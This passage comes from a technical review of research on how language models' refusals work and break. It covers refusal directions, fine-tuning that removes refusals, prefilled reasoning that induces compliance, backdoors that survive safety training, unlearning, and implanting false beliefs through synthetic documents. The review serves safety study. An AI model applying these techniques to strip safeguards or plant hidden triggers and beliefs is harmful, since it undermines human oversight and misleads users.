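For refusal, by contrast, the base model's direction had little in common with the chat model's. Du and colleagues could compute a refusal direction for the base model because it already refused 21 percent of harmful requests. Removing the chat model's own direction cut its refusals of harmful requests from 98 percent to 1 percent, whereas removing the base model's direction left them at 95 percent. The contrast is less sharp in a version of Llama that had gone through only the first stage of post-training, fine-tuning on examples. Adding the base model's direction made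 that version refuse 85 percent of harmless requests, so the direction still had some influence.

*Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) followed the same contrast through the training of Olmo 3, using cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles. After 1,000 training steps, a small set of directions that distinguish moral from neutral text already had a similarity of 0.869 to their final pretrained form, and this reached 0.999 by the end of pretraining. Fine-tuning then turned them by about 40 degrees, and later stages did not change them. The base model's refusal direction had a similarity of only 0.155 to the chat model's, about twice what comparable random directions would give.

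Reblitz-Richardson says that moral comprehension forms in pretraining. "Comprehension" may be too strong a word, because a simple classifier could detect moral content from the model's activity with 100 percent accuracy at every stage of training, which suggests that the test was easy.

The paper also tests which information refusal depends on by copying part of the model's activity from one request to a matched request that leads to the opposite moral judgment. The copied part covers 1, 3, 8 or 16 of the moral directions. Copying 16 directions reproduced 66 percent of the effect that copying all the activity had on the model's moral judgment. For refusal, the figure reached 27 percent at three directions and then stayed flat, near the 33 percent achieved by copying a single harm direction. Refusal in Olmo 3 apparently responds to a cue for harm and makes little use of the broader moral information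 that the model uses for moral judgments.

This would make refusal shallow in a more interesting sense than token position does, but the evidence is weak. It comes from 42 pairs of requests, the confidence interval for the difference between refusal and judgment includes zero, and this version of Olmo 3 refused only about 17 percent of even the most severe requests in one test. Llama-3.1-8B also behaved differently from Olmo 3, and its refusal and moral knowledge are not cleanly separable. The moral directions in Llama accounted for 85 percent of the effect on refusal and 79 percent of the effect on judgment, and removing refusal lowered the accuracy of the model's moral judgments from 75 to about 60 percent.

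### How the training method changes refusal

Chat models from different companies differ in many ways at once, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of any one difference. In *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026) started from three base models with 8 or 9 billion parameters and trained each in three ways. The first was plain fine-tuning on example answers. The second added written reasoning about whether each request was safe. The third, ORPO, used pairs of better and worse answers. The first two methods used the same 20,000 prompts, but ORPO needed a somewhat different dataset.

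The first figure in each cell of the table is the share of 2,000 disguised harmful requests that got a harmful answer, and the second is the share of 250 harmless but suspicious-looking requests that the model refused.

| Training | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-2-9B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 55.5% / 6.0% | 59.1% / 0.4% | 51.2% / 17.2% |
| Fine-tuning on answers | 47.8% / 59.6% | 44.2% / 36.0% | 35.3% / 62.4% |
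| Fine-tuning with reasoning | 45.3% / 42.8% | 38.6% / 0.8% | 36.6% / 24.0% |
| ORPO | 21.8% / 34.4% | 3.4% / 31.6% | 18.8% / 32.0% |

Plain fine-tuning mostly taught the models to refuse requests that look harmful. In Llama, it prevented few harmful answers and increased needless refusals tenfold. Counting only refusals would have greatly overstated the strength of the disposition it produced.

All three methods moved the refusal direction away from the base model's, each to a different place. The directions produced by plain fine-tuning and ORPO were closer to each other than either was to the one produced by fine-tuning with reasoning. In Llama and Qwen, the refusal signal peaked in the middle layers after plain fine-tuning and ORPO, but built up gradually through the network after fine-tuning with reasoning. The refusal direction therefore depends partly on the training method.

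Nguyen and colleagues also pushed the models toward refusal and measured their scores on a general exam. Gemma's scores stayed stable, while the score of the Llama model trained with plain fine-tuning fell from 35.5 percent to zero. Guessing on a multiple-choice exam would score far above zero, so the push probably disrupted the model's output in general rather than erasing its knowledge. Still, the difference between the models suggests that refusal is more closely tied to ability in some networks than in others. No method produced all three properties the researchers wanted: refusal spread over many components, safety without loss of ability, and behavior that small edits can correct.

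Training can also make refusal less dependent on one direction. In *Beyond Surface Alignment*, Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained models to refuse while removing the refusal direction at random layers and tokens, so the models had to rebuild refusal some other way. Across four model families, this reduced successful attacks by about 95 percent with little loss of ability.

### Whether refusal is the model's objective

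The case for the analogy is that refusal resembles the decoupled agent's second module, which learns values and a policy from a frozen description of the world. Post-training builds refusal on representations that it largely preserves, and in many models researchers can remove refusal with little effect on anything else. They know of no comparable way to remove a language model's factual knowledge as a whole.

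But the harm signal complicates this picture. In an agent like PlaNet, the reward model determines what counts as good or bad. A chatbot distinguishes harmful from harmless requests largely through representations learned in pretraining, and refusal is closer to a rule for acting on that distinction. The coin agent is a better comparison because its critic's evaluations could conflict with its actor's behavior. Even that comparison overstates how much the harm signal resembles a critic, because recognizing a request as harmful isn't the same as counting the harm against it.

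The more serious difficulty is that refusal is only one behavior. PlaNet would have nothing to plan for without its reward model, but the chat models kept answering questions, following instructions and solving problems without their refusal direction. Preliminary experiments by Arditi and colleagues suggest that their personality in conversation didn't change either. Most of what makes such a model behave as an assistant must therefore lie elsewhere, perhaps in features for the persona it adopts. The experiments show that the mechanism behind refusal can be thin, but it would be a mistake to infer the same of honesty or helpfulness, which they hardly examined.

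### Safety training that uses reasoning

Many newer models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers have begun to make safety part of that reasoning. *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026) describes deliberative alignment, which trains a model to identify the safety policies that apply to a request and reason about them before answering. In principle, this training should be less shallow, because the decision about how to respond no longer depends on the first few words of the answer and can draw on more of the model's knowledge.

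Training a model to reason doesn't by itself make it safe. In *FalseReject*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2025) trained the Llama-3 8B base model on 12,000 general reasoning examples. The model then solved 81 percent of a set of mathematics problems but responded safely to only 17 percent of the harmful requests in one test. When they added just 1,300 examples of reasoning about sensitive requests to the training data, the model responded safely to all the harmful requests and still solved 83 percent of the problems.

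Zhang and colleagues also repeated the measurement of KL divergence by token position, using small models trained on answers that explicitly weigh the safe and unsafe readings of a request. The divergence from the base model stayed high well past the fifth token, unlike in the official chat versions of Gemma and Llama. They interpret this as deeper alignment, but they measured divergence along refusals, whereas Qi and colleagues measured it along harmful answers. A high value late in a harmful answer suggests that safety training is still making the harmful text less likely. But Zhang and colleagues had trained their models to replace refusals with long, careful answers, so a high value along a refusal might only reflect the new style. Their tests against attacks are better evidence, and in those the trained models did as well as before or better.

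Nguyen and colleagues also found mixed results. Fine-tuning with reasoning greatly reduced needless refusals in Gemma and Qwen, as one would expect if the models were using more of what they knew about each request. But models trained this way still gave harmful answers to between 37 and 45 percent of the disguised harmful requests. ORPO, which used no reasoning, did much better on those requests, so a more spread-out refusal mechanism is not necessarily more reliable.

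Reasoning introduces another weakness, because changing a model's reasoning can change whether it refuses. Reblitz-Richardson tested this in GPT-OSS-20B, an open reasoning model from OpenAI, by supplying the start of its reasoning. When that text argued that a harmless request was harmful, the model refused in 7 of 7 cases. When it argued that a harmful request was acceptable, the model complied in 6 of 10. The samples are tiny, but the second result looks much like the earlier one with answers that had already begun to comply, except that the vulnerable point is the reasoning rather than the opening of the answer.

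## Fine-tuning experiments that remove refusals

Fine-tuning changes a model's weights and can remove refusals much more thoroughly than supplying the first words of the model's answer or reasoning, which leaves the weights unchanged. The fine-tuning experiments only partly support the claim that a language model's objective is more fragile than its knowledge, though people often cite them as evidence for it.

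### Harmful examples and harmless ones

In one of the best-known experiments, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023, *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*) fine-tuned two chat models, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama-2-7B, on small sets of harmful requests with compliant answers. They then tested the models on 330 other harmful requests and had GPT-4 grade the answers from 1 to 5 (most harmful). The share of GPT-3.5 Turbo's answers graded 5 rose from 1.8 percent to 88.8 percent after fine-tuning on 10 examples. Llama-2's share rose from 0.3 percent to 50.0 percent with 10 examples and to about 80 percent with 50, although its developers had used far more data to make it safe.

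The test requests were not in the training data, so the models had learned a general willingness to comply from ten examples. This willingness generalized very widely, which makes the experiment hard to cite as evidence that dispositions generalize poorly.

Fine-tuning on harmless data also weakened refusals. After training on Alpaca, a collection of ordinary instructions and answers, GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate of compliance with harmful requests rose from 5.5 to 31.8 percent, and Llama-2's rose from 0.3 to 16.1 percent. This result is more relevant to the gap between learned dynamics and learned objectives, because nothing in the data taught the models to comply with harmful requests. Refusals of requests about malware, fraud, economic harm and political campaigning weakened most.

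Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Routing Breaks*, found larger losses in newer models. The table gives the share of harmful requests that got an unsafe answer and the score on a four-option knowledge exam, before and after training on Alpaca. For the last two rows, they used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original weights and trains a small number of added ones.

| Harmless examples | Llama-3.1-8B, unsafe | Llama-3.1-8B, exam | Qwen2.5-7B, unsafe | Qwen2.5-7B, exam |
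|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.2% | 68.6% | 7.3% | 74.3% |
| 100, all weights | 75.4% | 55.0% | 63.6% | 69.7% |
| 5,000, all weights | 71.2% | 28.0% | 57.9% | 50.6% |
| 100, LoRA | 2.4% | 68.2% | 4.5% | 74.2% |
| 5,000, LoRA | 44.8% | 65.3% | 9.1% | 71.7% |

After fine-tuning on 100 examples, Qwen kept 91 percent of its exam margin over guessing but only 39 percent of its original rate of safe answers, which fits the usual summary that refusals vanish while general ability stays. Llama kept 69 percent and 26 percent. After 5,000 examples, Llama had lost more of its exam margin than of its safe answers, keeping 7 percent and 31 percent. Some of those answers may have been safe only because the model was too damaged to give useful ones. The comparison is also rough because it leaves out how often the models refused harmless requests.

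With LoRA, training on 100 harmless examples did not damage the refusals of the two models in the table. But LoRA isn't a dependable safeguard. In two versions of Llama that Guo and colleagues had given extra refusal training, unsafe answers rose from zero to 11.0 and 24.5 percent with LoRA. *RefusalGuard* (2026) also reports a substantial loss of safety in Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B after LoRA training on mathematics problems, though less than after training on harmful data. Still, the large differences in results with the same 100 examples show that the collapse depends heavily on how the training changes the weights.

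Developers' own later training stages can do much less damage. In *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026) tested Olmo 3 after each stage. On one set of harmful requests, the base model gave unsafe answers 39.0 percent of the time. Fine-tuning on example conversations reduced this to 3.0 percent, and after two further stages it was 3.9 percent. On another set, the later stages raised the unsafe rate from 4.8 to 9.8 percent. Safety examples in the training mix can help preserve refusals. When Qi, Zeng and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on 100 harmful examples, it gave harmful answers 91.8 percent of the time. Adding 100 safety examples to the mix reduced this to 23.0 percent.

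### Elasticity

*Language Models Resist Alignment* (Ji, Wang and colleagues, 2024) attributes the fragility of refusals to the amount of data used to train them. According to its theory, called elasticity, a fine-tuned model tends to revert toward what it learned from its larger dataset, normally the pretraining text.

A model that predicts text well can also compress it. A token that the model gave probability p takes −log₂ p bits to store, so a token with probability 1/2 takes one bit and a token with probability 1/8 takes three. Training on several datasets is then like compressing them all with one model of limited size. To keep the total short, the model should fit a larger dataset well, even at the expense of a smaller one.

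Call the pretraining data D₁, the alignment data D₂ and the new fine-tuning data D₃. Let γ₁ and γ₂ measure how badly the model fits D₁ and D₂, and let l be the size of D₃ divided by the size of D₂. Ji and colleagues prove that, while l is small,

dγ₂/dl = Θ(k × dγ₁/dl), where k = |D₁| / |D₂|.

The Θ means that the two sides are equal up to a constant factor. New data worsen the fit to both older datasets, but about k times as fast for the smaller one. The paper compares this to two springs joined end to end, where the same pull stretches the stiff spring less than the weak one.

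Olmo 3 was trained on up to 5.9 trillion tokens in pretraining and 45 billion in post-training, so the ratio k is about 131. If new data worsened the fit to the pretraining text by 0.001, it would worsen the fit to the post-training data by roughly 0.13. Only part of the post-training data concerns refusals. If that part were 1 percent, a figure made up for illustration, k would be about 13,000.

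The theory also predicts a rebound, in which more heavily aligned models lose their alignment faster when fine-tuned against it. Ji and colleagues trained models on between 1,000 and 10,000 examples of safe conversation, then on up to 2,000 unsafe ones. The models with more safe training started out safer but got worse more quickly, before the decline slowed. The same happened when they trained models to write positive film reviews and then negative ones, so the effect is not limited to safety. The rebound was stronger in larger models and in models with more pretraining.

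The mathematics treats the model as if it had trained on all three datasets together, but real training takes them in order, and the newest data may count for more. Ji and colleagues consider their assumption about the data's distribution the theory's main limitation. The results of Guo and colleagues also fit the rebound poorly. After 100 harmless examples, a Llama model trained on 256 extra refusal examples answered 85.7 percent of harmful requests, while one trained on 10,000 extra examples answered only 59.6 percent. This is not a direct refutation, because Guo and colleagues used harmless data to undo the training and Ji and colleagues used unsafe data.

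A more direct test is to measure whether a fine-tuned model has moved toward its base model. In *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) trained two chat models on 3,000 harmless examples and calculated the KL divergence of each from its pretrained and aligned versions. With randomly chosen examples, Qwen2.5-7B ended up closer to the pretrained version (0.15, against 0.23 for the aligned one). Llama-3.1-8B stayed much closer to the aligned version (0.11, against 0.55), yet its rate of unsafe answers tripled from 3.2 to 9.8 percent, which suggests that a model can lose refusals without moving far back toward its pretrained version.

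The effect of the choice of examples does fit elasticity. Examples that required large changes to the weights left both models closer to pretraining, and less safe, than examples that required moderate changes. But many of the examples requiring large changes were tasks with very short answers, unlike the chat models' usual wordy ones. Some of the return toward pretraining may therefore be a change in answer format that also weakened refusals.

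Even if elasticity is correct, it describes a gap between large and small datasets, not between knowledge and objectives. A fact learned from a few hundred fine-tuning examples should be as easy to remove as a refusal, and a disposition present throughout the pretraining text should be as hard to remove as knowledge of grammar.

### The geometric account

In *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026) begin by asking why training a model on mathematics problems can weaken its refusals. Fine-tuning a model with n weights moves it through an n-dimensional space, and refusals seem to be sensitive to movement in only a few directions. If d directions matter, a random move puts on average a fraction d/n of its squared length into them. With 1,000 sensitive directions and 3 billion weights, that is one part in 3 million. Training on mathematics problems should therefore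 almost always leave refusals intact.

Their answer is that the path of training bends. At each moment, training moves the weights in the direction that most reduces the error on the new task, and this direction changes as the weights change. If g is the gradient of the error at the start, then after a short training time t

change in weights ≈ −t g + (t²/2) (∇g) g,

where ∇g describes how the gradient changes as the weights move. Even if g has no component in the sensitive directions, (∇g) g may have one. The model then drifts into them by a distance that grows with t². The damage grows with the square of that distance, and so with t⁴. Doubling the training time multiplies the damage by 16. If it were 0.001 after 10 steps, it would be 0.016 after 20 and 0.256 after 40, which could easily look like a sudden collapse.

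The proof requires that refusals depend mainly on a few directions in the weights, that the new task's gradient at first has almost no component along them, and that the bending of the training path then moves the weights along them. It covers only the early part of training. Springer and colleagues confirmed that refusals depend on a few directions, but measuring the bending in a real model took too much computation, so they measured how far each completed fine-tuning run had moved the weights in the sensitive directions. This distance mostly separated the harmful datasets from the harmless ones when all the weights could change, but it showed no clear relation to harm with LoRA.

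They call the loss of alignment structurally inevitable under these conditions, but real fine-tuning doesn't always meet the conditions or cause visible damage. On their scale from 1 to 5, LoRA training on 100 mathematics problems raised the harmfulness of Qwen3-1.7B from 1.24 to 3.63. Training on the same problems changed Llama-3.2-3B's score only from 1.11 to 1.10.

Springer and colleagues' mathematics applies to skills as well as dispositions, and they say a model could also lose medical accuracy and factual correctness in this way. Their account therefore predicts that refusals are more fragile than knowledge only if refusals depend on fewer directions, or if new tasks bend the training path more strongly toward those directions.

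### Disconnected or erased

Guo and colleagues provide some evidence on the number of directions. They measured how much a small change in the weights would alter a model's probability of giving the right response. For refusals, a single direction accounted for 49 percent of the sensitivity they counted, compared with 27 percent for science questions. After fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples, the greatest sensitivity in one part of the last layer rose 11.2-fold for refusals and 1.2-fold for science questions.

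They conclude that safety training mainly connects representations of harmful content, which the model already has from pretraining, to refusing. Fine-tuning on harmless data then disrupts this connection near the output but leaves the representations in place. This would explain why refusals collapse so quickly and why they are easy to restore. Ten safety examples brought unsafe answers back to zero after training on 100 harmless examples, and 50 were enough after training on 5,000.

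Guo and colleagues also measured which next words the model favored at each layer. In the fine-tuned model, refusal words still gained strength from layer to layer, but compliance words gained strength earlier and ended up ahead. When they copied the last layer's activity from the aligned model into the fine-tuned one, they recovered 96.9 percent of the lost preference for refusing. This result is weak evidence about where the change occurred, because the last layer's activity almost completely determines the next word, so copying it would transfer nearly any difference between two models. Copying from earlier layers restored less, which is more informative because it suggests that the important changes came late in the network.

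In another test, Guo and colleagues started the fine-tuned models' answers with words such as "I'm sorry". In one model, this cut unsafe answers from 59.6 to 2.1 percent without any change to the weights. They take this as a sign that some effect of safety training had survived fine-tuning. But base models, which have had no safety training, also continue a refusal when someone else starts it. *Few Tokens, Big Leverage* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result for the base version of Qwen2.5-7B, where making 50 tokens typical of refusals, such as "I" and "cannot", more likely reduced successful attacks from 33.5 to 0.5 percent. So the test doesn't show whether fine-tuning disconnected the refusal behavior or erased it.

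The quick recovery is better evidence, but it needs to be compared with the number of examples a base model needs to learn to refuse. If ten were also enough for a base model, the recovery would show that refusals are easy to teach, not that they had survived. "Disconnected" is still the more plausible description, because harm signals remain in other models when refusals fail. However, what survives may mostly come from pretraining.

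### Behaviors that resist removal

If the amount of training data determines how long a behavior lasts, a safety behavior that begins in pretraining should outlast one that begins in post-training. Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Beyond Safe Data*, using small models of up to 4 billion parameters. For some models, they inserted a short verdict, safe or unsafe, after every passage of the pretraining text and continued to use verdicts in post-training. They trained other models with the verdicts only in post-training.

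Both kinds of model kept the habit after fine-tuning on harmless data. Under fine-tuning on harmful data, the habit that came only from post-training soon disappeared, while the one from pretraining was more persistent. This result supports elasticity's prediction about when a disposition will last and is hard to reconcile with the view that dispositions are inherently fragile.

In these tests, the protection depended on the developer mixing a few of the original training examples into the new data and prompting the model to begin each answer with a verdict. Without these measures, the rate of unsafe answers after harmful fine-tuning rose from 7.0 to 79.5 percent, even in the model trained in the habit since pretraining.

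Some undesirable behaviors can persist through safety training even though a model learned them late. One example is a backdoor, a behavior that a model shows only when its input contains a certain trigger, such as an odd phrase. Li and colleagues recount a 2024 study in which Hubinger and colleagues deliberately implanted backdoors and reported that they survived safety training by fine-tuning on examples, reinforcement learning and training against attacks.

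Elasticity doesn't readily explain why backdoors persist through safety training, since the data that implant a backdoor are tiny beside the pretraining text. A simpler explanation is that training mostly changes the behavior its examples elicit. Qi, Zeng and colleagues made a version of GPT-3.5 Turbo that gave answers with the highest harmfulness rating to 4.2 percent of plain requests and 63.3 percent of requests with a trigger. Safety training on plain requests would have little to correct in such a model. On this view, a backdoor persists because the later safety training fails to generalize to inputs with the trigger. This can't fully explain cases where the later training included attacks meant to expose the behavior.

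### Whether lost refusals are evidence of the gap

The coin agent failed with its weights unchanged, whereas fine-tuning changes a chatbot's weights. A chatbot that loses its refusals this way might have refused harmful requests in every new situation before the fine-tuning. The Llama model trained with 10,000 extra refusal examples is close to such a case. It gave no unsafe answers on a test whose requests came from a different collection than its training data, so its refusals generalized well. After fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples, it answered most of the same requests.

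Refusals can also fail to generalize without any further training. *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (2026) tested two versions of a reasoning model with added safety training. Both refused every harmful request that the text stated directly, but refused less reliably when they had to piece the request together from fragments. This kind of failure is the proper parallel to the coin experiment, provided the model worked out what the fragments added up to.

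There are still reasons to count the fine-tuning results as evidence. Soares's scenario involves an AI whose capabilities keep improving, and if the improvement comes from further training, the AI's objective has to survive that training as well as generalize. The same weakness might also cause an objective to fail in both ways. The verdicts that Li and colleagues added in pretraining made their models more resistant both to fine-tuning and to attacks that changed only the input. But this is weak evidence of a common cause, since a model with much more safety training could improve on each for separate reasons.

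Harmless fine-tuning allows a fairer comparison between refusals and knowledge, because the same change to the weights can damage both without targeting either. After 100 harmless examples, refusals held up worse than knowledge in both models that Guo and colleagues tested. Harmful fine-tuning targets refusals directly, so a fair comparison would require researchers to use as many examples to teach the model false facts.

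### Retraining an agent's reward

The matching experiment on an agent would retrain its objective and check whether its knowledge of its world changed. In PlaNet, researchers could retrain the reward model on a few new labels and leave the dynamics model alone, which would probably be quick. If the reward were a weighted sum of features that the agent already computes, like the score from a reward model's added layer, they could reverse the objective by changing the sign of every weight, and the agent would plan toward the opposite goal at its next decision. Its predictions would be as accurate as before because nobody had retrained the dynamics model. None of this would show that the old objective generalized badly. A thermostat, for example, holds its target in any weather even though the target is easy to change.

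Agents without a separate reward model would probably take longer to retrain. A value function has to relearn the value of every state that leads to the new goal, and a policy has to learn new actions. In some agents, the objective is hard to overwrite. After Armstrong and colleagues briefly retrained their coin agent toward the coin, it still missed the coin in more than a quarter of levels. Brown and Young's maze agents still valued features of their first target after a second stage of training.

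A language model has no separate reward component either, yet fine-tuning on 100 examples or fewer can remove most of its refusals. One likely reason is that the model could already both comply and refuse before its safety training, because it had read many examples of each. Fine-tuning would then only have to change which of the two it does, whereas the coin agent had never learned to go back for a coin.

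A closer match to a chatbot would be an agent that first learned to seek both coins and walls, and then had a short final stage of training that rewarded only coins. If training on a few levels that rewarded walls made it seek walls again, it would have lost its objective much as a chatbot loses its refusals. Researchers would still have to move the coin, without retraining the agent, to find out whether its objective generalized.

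## Experiments that remove, implant or overwrite facts

Ten training examples can remove a chatbot's refusals while leaving it able to name the capital of France. Those experiments weren't designed to make it forget that fact, so they are weak evidence for the common conclusion that a chatbot's knowledge is harder to change than its objectives.

Several groups of researchers have experimented directly on the facts that language models learn. Some try to delete private or dangerous information from trained models, which they call machine unlearning. Others plant false beliefs in a model or filter a whole subject out of its pretraining text.

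### Removed facts that come back

Unlearning usually consists of more training. One common method, gradient difference, minimizes

−(loss on the facts to remove) + α × (loss on text to keep),

so the model gets worse at the target facts while α protects the rest. Another method, RMU, disrupts the model's internal activity when a text concerns the target subject. A third simply trains the model on wrong answers.

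Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, tested whether such methods delete information or only hide it. They chose facts that reveal almost nothing about one another, such as the years of unrelated events, and divided them into five groups of 157. They applied unlearning to all five groups, retrained the model on four and tested it on the fifth. Knowing the year of one event is no help in guessing another, so if the model did well on the fifth group, the information must still have been in its weights. Their measure was

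recovery rate = accuracy of the unlearned model after retraining / accuracy of the original model after retraining.

For facts that Llama 3 8B had learned in pretraining, the recovery rate was at least 88 percent with all three methods, as long as the unlearning did little damage to other knowledge. This rate slightly overstates how much information survived, because guessing among four options already earns 25 percent, but most of the information did survive. If the original model scored 60 percent, for example, a recovery rate of 88 percent would mean a score of 53, or 79 percent of the original margin over guessing.

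Later studies recovered facts in other ways. *Understanding the Dilemma of Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2025) did so without changing the weights, by emphasizing certain keywords in the prompt. *Leak-Resistant Unlearning* (2026) reports that questions requiring multi-step reasoning often recovered more than direct questions did, which suggests that unlearning had blocked the most obvious way to retrieve a fact but not others.

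Researchers disagree about which retraining texts best restore removed facts. In *BLUR* (2025), even barely relevant text raised scores on the removed material, and closely related text raised them more. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) argues that the form of the sentences matters more than their topic. Retraining on sentences in the same format about other people restored the removed facts, while retraining on differently worded text about the people in those facts did not. If so, retraining mainly restores the model's ability to answer that kind of question.

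How much removed material comes back also depends on the unlearning method. *Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope* (2025) scored this recovery, with higher scores meaning more material came back. After retraining on related text, RMU scored 0.79 and another method, NPO, scored 0.69. After fine-tuning on unrelated mathematics problems, RMU scored only 0.32, but NPO scored 0.60.

These results, including the 88 percent figure, suggest both that facts persist in a model, which is the usual reading, and that unlearning is fragile. Unlearning trains a model, late in its training, not to produce certain answers, and a little further training undoes this, much as it undoes refusals.

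Better unlearning methods remove more of the facts. *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (2025) trained a fresh network to imitate an unlearned model's outputs. The copy resisted relearning far better than the model it imitated, presumably because the facts still hidden in the old weights were not passed on. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) applied Deeb and Roger's test to a newer method and also recovered fewer facts, even when it compared models that had seemed to lack the facts equally before retraining.

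### Facts learned late

Deeb and Roger also taught the model random birthdays for invented people, then removed them and ran the same test. The recovery rate stayed high with RMU but fell below 35 percent with the other two methods. A model that had never seen the birthdays reached 31.2 percent accuracy after the same retraining. If the original model knew nearly all of them, a recovery rate of 35 percent is close to the result for a model that never learned them.

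This is the most important result here for the dynamics-objective gap, because birthdays are plainly facts, yet two ordinary methods removed them almost entirely. The obvious difference between these birthdays and the year of a famous event is that the model learned the birthdays in fine-tuning. But a random birthday is also connected to less of what the model has read.

Chew, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Really Measuring Forgetting?*, matched the content more closely, using models that take both images and text. They compared real faces with invented identities and real landmarks with fictitious ones, which they added by fine-tuning. In both models they tested, under identical unlearning, knowledge from fine-tuning dropped sharply during the first pass through the data, while knowledge from pretraining decayed much more slowly. They measured only how fast the answers disappeared,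 so retraining might have brought some of them back.

They also prove that, under certain assumptions, removing pretrained knowledge always means losing some other knowledge. A developer can remove fine-tuned knowledge without this loss by restoring the weights from before fine-tuning. The same is true of anything a model learned late. For example, restoring the base model removes trained refusals but keeps what the model learned in pretraining.

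### Lost knowledge and lost access

A model can fail a question because it has lost the fact or because it can no longer retrieve it. Chew and colleagues found an example of the second with RMU, an unlearning method. In one test, RMU cut a model's accuracy on pictures of the targeted people and things from 88.8 to 2.5 percent, but accuracy on text-only questions fell only from 86.3 to 83.9 percent.

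The same thing happens by accident when a model learns something new. In *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025) pretrained a model on the biographies of 100,000 invented people and taught it to answer questions about them. They then trained it on questions about 20,000 new people. Within 150 steps, its accuracy on the original questions fell from nearly 100 percent to about 10. After they retrained it on half of the original questions, it again answered almost all of the other half correctly. The same retraining still recovered 96 percent when done at the end of the new training.

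Knowledge can therefore be lost as abruptly as refusals. Zheng and colleagues also tested whether a Llama-2 chat model's refusals could be recovered in a similar way. Ten examples that cast the model as an absolutely obedient agent cut its rate of safe answers from 100 percent to zero, and ten examples of refusals then brought the rate back to about 99 percent.

They treat the two recoveries as the same phenomenon, but the recovery of facts is much better evidence that the model had kept what it seemed to lose. The model can't work out one invented person's birthday from another's, so a correct answer shows that it had kept that fact. Refusals all follow one rule, so ten examples might have taught the habit from scratch, as in the quick recovery that Guo and colleagues found.

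Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, worked out how facts can vanish and return. In their simplest model, the subject of each fact has a key, a list of numbers

k = √α μ + √(1 − α) e,

where μ is common to all subjects, e is specific to one, and α sets how much the keys have in common. The network turns each key into an internal state and reads the answer from that. Training on new facts also changes the states of old ones, roughly according to

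change in an old fact's state ≈ −α × average error signal from the new facts.

If the new answers all come from one part of the vocabulary, their error signals share a direction, so training moves every old state the same way. Suppose two old facts have the states (1, 0) and (0, 1), and training adds (9, 9) to both, making them (10, 9) and (9, 10). The difference between them doesn't change, but the network rescales each state to a standard length, which makes them about (0.74, 0.67) and (0.67, 0.74). Both facts are still there, but their states are now so similar that the network can barely distinguish them.

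Later the shift also interferes with the new facts, because it obscures the differences between them. Training then reduces the shift, and some of the old facts return without any retraining on them. Meanwhile, small changes specific to each fact accumulate and slowly but permanently erode that fact. In a pretrained language model, Palit and colleagues restored old facts by removing a single direction from each weight update.

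They studied only facts, but the mechanism may explain why refusals are so fragile. Arditi and colleagues found that removing one direction from a model's activity disables most of its refusals. If harmless fine-tuning happens to shift the model's states along that direction, all the refusals could fail together, as a whole group of facts did in this study. On this account, refusals would be fragile because they all depend on the same direction, not because they belong to an objective.

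Rehearsal, or including examples of what a model already knows or does in its fine-tuning data, protects both facts and refusals. *Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition* (2026) fine-tuned a model on identifiers from a biological database. Among the identifiers the model already knew, its knowledge of those in the training data was 90 percent less likely to degrade than its knowledge of those left out. Mixing safety examples into fine-tuning data similarly preserves refusals.

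### False facts that take hold

In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) used synthetic documents to give a finished chatbot robust new beliefs, which is evidence against the view that late training is always shallow. They had a language model generate 40,000 news articles, textbook passages and other texts written as if a false claim were true, for example that cakes bake at 450°F rather than 350°F. They mixed these with an equal number of ordinary web pages and fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B on them. They implanted 24 false claims in all, usually one at a time.

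The model used its new beliefs in tasks that never mentioned them, such as writing code for a smart oven and estimating a bakery's maintenance budget, which depends on how hot its ovens run. Most of the beliefs also survived a warning that the model had been trained on something false, and a four-turn debate with another model that pointed out contradictions. Longer reasoning made little difference. Putting the claim in the prompt worked about as well until someone challenged it, when the model often abandoned the belief. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) trained a model to accept claims from its prompt, but even those beliefs resisted push-back less than beliefs implanted by documents.

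The oven and debate tests measured generalization, because the weights stayed fixed during them. Claims taught late in training generalized widely, except when they contradicted basic knowledge. A model trained to believe that gravity follows an inverse cube law used that law to solve physics problems, but identified it as false when asked to criticize a text that stated it. The model's belief depended on context, as refusals often do.

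Slocum and colleagues also implanted 20 false and 20 true claims in a smaller model, then trained simple classifiers to tell true statements from false ones by the model's internal activity. The classifiers detected most of the false claims, but none of those about events after the model's training data ended, and only two of five about somewhat earlier events. The beliefs hardest to distinguish from real knowledge were thus the ones with the least pretraining to overcome.

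In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) added incorrect scientific texts late in a model's training, hoping to make a subject harder to relearn, but found no convincing benefit. They suspect that the documents did not form a coherent false picture because they were written one by one. Slocum and colleagues, by contrast, had built each claim into a detailed account of a world where it was true.

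Implanting beliefs can also damage untargeted knowledge. In *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto*, Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues (2026) trained chat models on documents about AI systems with odd behaviors, such as promoting themselves. The documents mentioned invented companies and products as if they existed. Afterward, one model gave Harry Potter a 55 percent chance of being real, up from 1 percent.

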